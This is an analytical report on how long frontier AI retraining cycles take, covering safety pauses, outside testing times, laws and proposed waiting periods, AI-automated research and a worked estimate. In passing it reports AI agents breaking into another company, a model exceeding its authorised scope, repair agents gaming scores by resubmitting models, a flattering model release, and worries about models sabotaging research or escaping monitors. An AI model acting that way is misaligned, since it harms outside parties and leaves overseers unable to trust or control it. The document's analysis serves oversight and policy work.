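AI companies also seem to be stopping for less serious reasons. In July, OpenAI paused its training after its agents had broken into another company. In September, limited internet access was enough to cause a pause, and Anthropic's delay in November happened without an incident. Holds could therefore become more common even if models behaved no worse.

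Better training could reduce these delays. Astra's results in the simulated July test suggest that a more capable model can also be better behaved. But OpenAI then shelved Astra's successor for going beyond its authorised scope, so the improvement isn't reliable.

Competition may limit how long companies are willing to wait. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Axios quotes Anthropic's safety policy as saying that the world could be less safe if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards. Anthropic has also introduced a waiting period before a newly trained model can help build its successors. UNN reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but the company chose 14. This wait applies to every new frontier model, so p is 1. If the next cycle can't start without the new model's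 help, the wait adds the full 14 days.

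## How much time do outside reviewers and rules add?

Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's pauses were the companies' own choices. Other delays come from outside, when independent testers need time with a model or a law requires the developer to do something before release. Either kind of delay can add weeks to a cycle or no time at all, depending on how much other work the developer can continue in the meantime.

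### How long outside testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing. GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had just days with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times based its account on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

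The six-month figure covers roughly the whole gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, while "just days" is how long some of o3's testers had. METR, which also tested o3, had 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. Testing got shorter, but probably by less than the comparison suggests.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain part of the change, but the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run one kind of test only on older, less capable models. In this test, specialists train a model further on custom data to see how much it could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. Skipping a test also saves time, but the developer learns less.

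Critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. If testing an unfinished checkpoint is good enough, testers can start before training ends.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and testers have published. Its author compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it. These are the entries for 2025 and 2026:

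| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Less than 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
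| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and SecureBio tests what models know about dangerous biology. The list leaves out models whose testers published no duration, so these times may not be typical of the industry. The times also don't show a steady decline. METR had longer to test GPT-5 than it had to test GPT-4.5 six months earlier, and the shortest times were for Anthropic's models.

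### Did any release wait for them?

No release on the list was delayed because an outside tester needed more time. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI's outside red-teamers for GPT-4o worked from early March until late June 2024, about six weeks after the model's launch on 13 May.

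The clearest case is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It judged that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. The release date determined how much testing took place, so the review added no time.

Let W be the time that outside testers need, and R the time between giving them a suitable checkpoint and the date on which the developer would otherwise release the model. The review then delays the release by

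max(0, W − R)

For GPT-5, W was 21 days and R was 28, so the delay was zero. The UK AI Security Institute began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 November 2025, 11 days before release. If the institute had needed four weeks for testing, Anthropic would have had to release the model 17 days later or provide a checkpoint 17 days earlier.

The same formula shows how outside review could become a bottleneck. Suppose a developer has 28 days of its own work left when testers receive the model, and AI help cuts that to 7. A 21-day outside review that used to add no time would now add 14 days.

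AI can help outside testers as well, but they may spend much of their time waiting for access. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Faster analysis would have done little to prevent that delay, but OpenAI could have shortened the review by preparing the records in advance.

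Earlier access would reduce the conflict between thorough review and fast release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for it on safety grounds, because a model can do harm while only the developer's staff use it, and someone could steal its weights before release. METR wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training starts. In the formula, earlier testing makes R larger, but later changes to the model still need checking.

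### Assessors inside the company

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work with its researchers and internal records. Their assessments cover training and internal use, and last much longer than most pre-release tests.

Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce, a research group that studies the behaviour of AI systems, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning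 run. Goodfire, which builds tools for inspecting the inside of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

These assessments run alongside OpenAI's development work, and the terms OpenAI announced don't make any release depend on the results. A company that releases a model every six weeks would put out two or three during Apollo's four months, so the findings would mostly affect later models. However, OpenAI requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. An assessor's finding could delay a release through those reviews.

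Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators access like that of employees. Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI said the new terms fell short. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, for example, and can talk only to certain staff. Wider access might make a review faster as well as better, because assessors wouldn't have to negotiate for each set of records.

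Negotiating what evaluators may publish can add more time, though it delays public knowledge of a fault more than it delays the release. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later said its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and evaluators could disclose major redactions.

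### Which laws make a developer wait?

A legal rule that sets aside time before release can directly lengthen a retraining cycle. A rule that requires a document by the release date adds time only if the document isn't ready. A deadline for reporting an accident doesn't lengthen the cycle, because it applies only after the accident.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists notification, evaluation, risk assessment and reduction, and some cybersecurity among the requirements for selling such a model in the EU. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. An appendix to the code gives "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Signatories also give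 the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time it goes on the market.

Twenty business days is four weeks, longer than any testing time in the table above. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems. The code's figure covers testing and adds no idle period between the last test and the release, so a developer that gives testers a representative checkpoint four weeks before its planned release date can follow the code without any delay. A developer that gives them three working days, as the UK institute had for Claude Opus 4.6, would need to add another 17.

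California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report must cover their assessments of catastrophic risk, their evaluations, and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same requirements. Neither law makes the developer wait after publishing. The report needs the final test results, so part of it has to be written at the end of the cycle, but AI could draft most of it beforehand.

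Both states also set deadlines for reporting accidents. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives 72 hours. These duties take staff time but don't stop the developer from training or releasing a model while it prepares the report.

US Executive Order 14409 comes closest to a waiting period, though it is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes how it works. Agencies develop a classified test of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed the threshold. The government then asks for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developer first releases them to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

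| Rule | Status | What happens before release | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code voluntary | Evaluation, risk assessment and a safety report | Four weeks of testing, which can overlap with other work |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A public transparency report | Time to finish the report |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | A public transparency report | Time to finish the report |
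| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary | Government access to designated models | Up to 30 days, less any overlap |

The 30 days could overlap with the developer's final tests. If those take 20 days on the same checkpoint, the order adds at most 10 days. But the overlap is harder to plan because the test is classified, so a developer can't run it in advance to see whether its model will qualify. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal to have independent research centres run the assessments. According to the proposal, coordination would probably take more time, but the gain in credibility would be worth it.

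Governments have also delayed individual models without a general rule. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that in 2026 the US government used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Such orders are much harder for a developer to plan for than a known 30-day review.

### Ten to ninety days before internal use

All of these rules concern release outside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait before the developer's own staff can use a model for anything beyond safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some faults are hard to trigger quickly, including those involving long tasks, memory or many agents working together.

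The waiting period starts when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if the weights do, so the developer can't swap in another model after the wait without being detected. The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. A minimum capability level exempts harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claims an exemption faces a penalty.

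Training can continue during the wait. Suppose a run lasts 60 days, the wait is 10 days, and the developer files a checkpoint every 10 days. On day 60 staff can start using the checkpoint from day 50, and on day 70 they get the final one. They still receive a new model every 10 days, but each is 10 days old, so the rule lengthens the cycle but not the interval between releases. The extra delay is less than 10 days if the developer would have spent part of that time testing anyway.

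annawang considered stopping further training as well, and rejected the idea partly because developers would then offer fewer checkpoints for testing. The incentive is easy to see in the example. If each of six filings stopped training for 10 days, the 60-day run would take 120. A developer would be tempted to file once, at the end, when a serious fault is most expensive to repair. A pause in training would also let better methods pile up unused, so that capabilities might jump when it ended.

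Repairs are a bigger problem for the proposal. Suppose testers find a serious fault on day 6 and engineers fix it by day 9. The repaired weights have a new hash, which restarts the wait, so staff can't use them until day 19. With a 90-day wait, a fault found on day 60 and repaired in three days would delay internal use until day 153. Ordinary repairs would have to wait, but in an emergency, such as countering a model that is already doing damage, an auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint for that incident only.

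annawang mentions the option of starting the clock from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the repaired one. This would remove most of the added delay for small repairs, but the auditor would have to judge similarity, and a small change to the weights can have unexpected effects.

The ten-day wait would have given Anthropic more time than the 24 hours it allowed itself for Mythos Preview, enough to run a 34-hour test several times and read a sample of the results carefully. But Anthropic found the most worrying behaviour only when staff used the model for real work, which the rule would postpone. A longer wait would therefore help much more with faults that testers can reproduce than with those that depend on ordinary use.

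### Nine-month-old models for AI research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a different kind of limit in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under this limit, a company could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, but it could sell its newest model to customers immediately.

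The rule is meant to slow the loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its own goals. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release some models to the public before using them for research, which would give society more time to see what is coming. Because the rule would restrict companies most when AI is greatly speeding up research, people who doubt that this will happen should expect the burden to be small.

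The limit lengthens a retraining cycle by reducing the speed-up from AI help, not by adding a stage. In the first section's example, AI help can't shorten 8 days of the cycle but can shorten the other 12. If the newest model made the 12-day part four times as fast, the cycle would take 8 + 12/4 = 11 days. If a nine-month-old model made it only twice as fast, the cycle would take 14 days. To enforce the limit, auditors would need to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

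The group would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless companies exploited them. Without such exceptions, the rule could slow repairs too, since a company might have to trace a fault with an older model instead of its best one. In the long run, the group prefers a more flexible system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum. A fixed delay applies whether or not a model is dangerous, while a limit on risk would give companies a reason to choose safer methods.

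### How much time would a wait buy?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. One is speed limits on self-improving AI, such as the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei recommends. Anthropic's version is a 14-day wait that starts when training ends for each model that advances the frontier, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

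*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of waiting periods using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits but still modest, because researchers keep working with the previous AI, which is only slightly behind. A straight line through the two results gives about 184 days for a 90-day wait, though the model might not be linear. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but on these estimates his proposal would add less than that. The estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how much each new AI speeds up research, which nobody can check yet.

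Even a few months' delay could be useful if people learned something from it. A harm that takes 30 days of use to appear won't show up in a 10-day wait, and may not show up in 90 days if only testers are using the model. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would therefore require 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would bar companies from using unreleased models in their internal research. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the capability index in a METR report.

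Both proposals let real users try the model during the waiting period, which exposes them to its faults. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding a model back probably reduces the risk of misuse in the short term. Its main argument is that delaying only the public release leaves the company's staff using a more capable model in private, so regulators should slow internal use and development too. A company would then have to make the model safe enough for the public before benefiting from it. This requirement might make the company more careful, or it might push the company to release the model too early to start the waiting period sooner.

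A wait is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for the dates of its postponed training run, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14 days. Filing hashes with an auditor would establish when a wait begins but wouldn't show what staff did with the model afterwards, so an assessor would also need access to internal logs.

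How much ground a company loses by waiting depends on who else has to wait. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A 90-day wait could use up such a lead if only one company had to wait. A US law would put American companies on equal terms but would not bind developers in China. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. This would not slow progress from their own research. The group proposes a limit on risk that the US would relax if China sped up, and says the US should match China if it adopted similar rules.

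## How short could the whole cycle become with AI doing the human work?

Rules and reviews take up only part of the time between two versions of a model. It also takes time for people to diagnose faults, write training tasks, run trial experiments, read the results and decide what to do next. In 2026, AI systems took over a growing share of this work, though most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them.

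### How much of the work AI does now

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a short instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

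None of it was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would identify a problem, then devise, build, test and deploy a solution without human help. Those steps make up nearly a whole retraining cycle.

All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic worked them out from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that AI systems may be judging work that AI produced.

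The share of work that AI does also doesn't show how much faster the work gets overall. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Some tasks could still have sped up far more than that. If AI made half of the work ten times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would be only 1.8 times as fast.

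Reading records is one of the tasks where AI saves a lot of human time. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to a person. Assuming each takes an hour to read, one or two people working 40 hours a week could read the 50, but reading all 100,000 would take 2,500 people.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The agents' success rates on real research tasks, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

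Human help may take only a minute to give, but the agent has to wait until someone gives it. Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to do a task that would take a person six hours, and stops once to ask a question. If a researcher answers after 20 minutes, the task takes an hour. If the agent asks at 7 p.m. and the researcher answers at 9 a.m., it takes nearly 15 hours. A company could shorten these waits by staffing its research around the clock, even if the agents didn't improve.

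High-level planning is still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents write. People set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic gave METR much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR reports that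 much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that public evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Automated researchers repairing a model

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the part of a retraining cycle between finding a fault and having a repaired model. The tests covered ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

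For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results so far, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. An AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

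Chen and colleagues scored each method by what share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on just one benchmark scored zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

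For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven faults for which the researchers had ideas, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison overstates the agents' lead because the researchers had one attempt, with no revisions, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which probably did well by luck. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero and passed the ability checks, the agents took 8.6 hours to do so.

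The experiment that best matches a retraining cycle used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, roughly one every 70 minutes. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit of ten faults, while the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training, scored 72%.

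That repair is fast, but it covers only faults that someone had already defined and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real cycle often includes. They also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method, but the researchers had to build a system to find them.

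### When output doubles and the wait grows

Faster work at one stage can create a queue at the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 28 months of internal records from a medium-sized software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The company doesn't develop frontier AI models, but the records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

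The company reached its target after ten months, when each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests and the total had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. By one estimate, a developer's output rose about 12% when they first used AI and doubled only after about nine months of use.

For a retraining cycle, the more relevant measure is how long one change takes from first draft to completion. Once the company had set its target, changes labelled as AI-written took 22% longer than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Extra corrections don't seem to explain the delay, because the number of review rounds was the same. This is a correlation, and AI-written changes may be harder in ways the records don't capture. He and colleagues think the true delay could be larger,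 since the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

Human code review has also become the constraint at Anthropic, which describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In the formula F + C/s, the speed-up s can therefore be large for writing code but 1 or less for checking it.

### The estimate

No developer has published a complete breakdown of a cycle by stage, so the table below is a worked example. Each cell gives today's time, then the minimum time if AI did all the compressible work instantly. R marks the one number that a developer reported, and all the others are assumptions.

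| Stage | Live-feedback update (hours) | Post-training refresh (days) | New base model (days) | What AI can compress | Source of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reactions and outcomes | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | Almost nothing | Events in the world |
| Diagnosis, training tasks, trial runs | 0.5 → 0 | 14 → 2 | 60 → 15 | Reading results, writing tasks and code | Arithmetic |
| Training | 1.5 → 1.5 | 10 → 7 | 100 → 97 | Time lost to failed runs | Arithmetic |
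| Testing and repair | 0.5 → 0.5 | 14 → 5 | 28 → 12 | Writing tests, reading transcripts, finding causes | Arithmetic, statistics and the longest test |
| Review and decision | 0.5 → 0 | 7 → 4 | 14 → 8 | Preparing records, drafting reports | Choice |
| Staged rollout | None | 9 → 9 | 9 → 9 | Almost nothing | Choice, to get a full week of use |
| Whole cycle | 5 (R) → 4 | 57 → 30 | 214 → 144 | | |

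The five hours come from Cursor, but the split between stages is invented. The refresh includes a 7-day training run plus an average of three days lost to failures. It rolls out to 1% of users for a day, 10% for a day and 50% for a week. The two-day minimum for diagnosis is a little less than the 60 hours Sonnet 5 needed.

The longest single test takes 1.5 days, about as long as the 34-hour cybersecurity runs at Anthropic. Each repair takes two days of retraining and another round of tests. Testing and repair therefore take 1.5 + (2 + 1.5) = 5 days for the refresh, which has one repair, and 12 days for a new base, which has three.

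The new base model has 90 days of pretraining, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, followed by the same post-training as the refresh. It also has 42 days of testing and review, the time between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement. The estimate holds the number of chips and the amount of computation fixed because Davidson's models already cover the possibility that AI finds more efficient training methods.

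Today's times already include today's AI help, so s measures only the further speed-up. Applying T(s) = F + C/s gives these cycle times:

| Update | Today | s = 3 | s = 10 | No limit on s | Longest remaining stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live-feedback update | 5 hours | 4 h 20 min | 4 h 6 min | 4 hours | Collecting reactions, 2 hours |
| Post-training refresh | 57 days | 39 days | 32.7 days | 30 days | Staged rollout, 9 days |
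| New base model | 214 days | 167 days | 151 days | 144 days | Training, 97 days |

The refresh gains the most, but it becomes only 1.9 times as fast. Speeding up the human work threefold (s = 3) achieves two thirds of the possible saving. The refresh's longest stages today are diagnosis and testing, at 14 days each, but at s = 3 the longest is the rollout, and making AI better at research won't shorten it. The live loop changes least because software already does nearly everything in it.

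Halving the rollout would shorten the refresh from 32.7 days to 28.2 at s = 10, and from 30 to 25.5 with no limit on s. But a 4.5-day rollout can't cover a full week of use, so the company would learn less about how people use the model. Halving the review instead would save about two days in either case. For a new base model, halving either stage would save less than five days out of more than 140, while pretraining on three times as many chips could save up to 60 days.

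Using a single value of s is the weakest part of this estimate, because the software company's records suggest that AI speeds up making things but not checking them. In the refresh, testing and review take 12 of the 27 compressible days. If those 12 days stayed the same and AI did everything else instantly, the cycle would take 42 days rather than 30. If the extra output also doubled the human time spent on checking, the cycle would take 54 days, almost as long as today.

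Overlapping the stages would shorten the cycle. The table adds their times as if each stage began only after the previous one ended, but outside reviewers can start while the company is still testing. If the refresh's review ran entirely alongside its testing, the cycle would take 50 days today and 26 at the limit.

### What release dates can confirm

We can compare these figures with public release dates, though those dates show the time between releases, not the length of a cycle. The table covers the main Claude Opus and GPT models.

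| Releases | First and last dates | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 7 August 2025 to 23 April 2026 | 52 days, over five intervals |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 24 November 2025 to 5 February 2026 | 73 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | 5 February to 24 July 2026 | 56 days, over three intervals |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | 23 April to 3 September 2026 | 67 days, over two intervals |
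| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 24 July to 22 September 2026 | 60 days |

The 57 days assumed for a refresh are in the middle of this range, but that is weak support for the assumption because cycles can overlap. When a company starts cycles at a steady rate, the cycle time equals the interval between releases multiplied by the number of cycles under way. The roughly 60 days between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would mean a 60-day cycle if Anthropic ran one at a time, or a 120-day cycle if it ran two at once. Neither company has said how many it runs.

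Dates from within a single cycle are a better test, but few are public. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before release, while the table allows 21 days for testing and reviewing a refresh. Six months passed between GPT-4's training and its release, far more than the 42 days assumed for a new base model. The assumed times may be too short for a company that takes unusual care.

Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26%. If that had made the compressible work three times as fast, the refresh would have fallen from 57 days to 39, and a 60-day interval to about 41, with the same number of cycles under way. The observed intervals didn't shrink in this way. OpenAI's grew, partly because of its safety holds during the summer.

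AI may still have saved time. A company that finishes its experiments sooner can run more of them before the release instead of releasing earlier, just as developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, though it also had much more computing power than before. On this reading, companies have so far used AI's help more to add to each release than to release sooner.

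### Would competition remove the chosen waits?

People set much of these floors and could decide to lower them. In the refresh, review and rollout take 13 of the 30 days, so a company that dropped both would have a 17-day cycle. For a new base model, dropping both would cut the cycle from 144 days to 127. Competitive pressure to be less cautious could therefore shorten refreshes by a much larger proportion.

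There is good evidence that people check less of the work when there is too much of it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company had more changes than its reviewers could handle and let more changes skip human review, though nobody seems to have decided that human review mattered less.

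*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but less uniform pattern in a sample of 54,000 to 162,000 completed changes per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. But among a group the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of change.

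AI companies have also cut short the waits before a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo, which had judged that it needed significantly more time to do one. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users to everyone within two days.

Some of this caution may have had little benefit. When human review decreased at the software company, developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes. He and colleagues warn that such measures miss slow damage, like code that becomes hard to maintain, but they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. If the same were true of model releases, a company could cut its review time with little harm.

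Skipping the rollout lets the company reach full use nine days earlier, but it doesn't make slow faults appear any sooner. Every user is exposed to such a fault until the company discovers it.

Since July 2026, the largest companies have also added waiting time. OpenAI and Anthropic have paused training, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A company can have commercial as well as safety reasons to support rules that bind its competitors. But these waits followed serious incidents, so competition may not always shorten waiting time.

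OpenAI's computing figures suggest why a company might tolerate a delay. In the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, its chip allocation for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Holding back one model therefore disrupted the company less than stopping all of its training would have. This reduces the pressure to end such a hold early, but it also means that a hold on one model may barely slow a company's research as a whole.

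The 17-day cycle is therefore possible, and a company that feared losing its lead might well attempt it. The evidence suggests that pressure weakens routine checks most easily, because people can review less carefully without announcing it. Companies seem less willing to give up a waiting period they adopted after an accident, at least while people remember the accident.

### Will more capable models need longer tests?

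The other objection is that the minimum time for testing will rise. Chen and colleagues trained small models for 30 minutes each, so their agents could try hundreds of ideas. They warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that reliably observing them could take many long runs. Progress on alignment might then fall behind progress on capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

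If the longest necessary test grew from 1.5 days to 7 and nothing else changed, a refresh with one repair would need 7 + (2 + 7) = 16 days of testing instead of 5, which would raise its minimum from 30 days to 41. A new base model with three repairs would need 34 days of testing instead of 12, for a total of 166 days.

The test has to last that long only if the model takes that long to reach the fault. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. A model that writes quickly might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person a week, unless it had to wait for other people or slow programs. If models become faster as well as more capable, tests may lengthen much more slowly than tasks.

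Chen and colleagues propose two ways to limit the delay. A model could learn to predict which repairs will work, so the company runs its long tests on the most promising ones. Researchers could also look for quick measurements that reliably predict the results of long runs. Both would reduce the number of long tests during repair, but the final model would still need at least one complete round of them.

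Longer runs might make testing take more time, and so might using AI agents for alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that these agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Much of the research involves judgements that are hard to check. A company could then be confident that its next model is safe when it isn't.

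If that is right, the estimate for the refresh is too optimistic in assuming that AI can do nine of the 14 days of testing and repair, including reading transcripts and finding causes. The work on automated researchers supports this assumption for faults with a good benchmark. For faults that nobody has defined, relying on AI judgement would shorten the cycle but weaken the evidence, so a careful company would keep its own experts on the work, at human speed.

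The two objections change the estimate in opposite directions. If a company dropped its review and rollout but its longest test grew to a week, a refresh would take at least 28 days, almost the same as the 30 in the table. The company would spend that time differently, with more than half of it on testing and none on checking how the model behaves with a small group of users.
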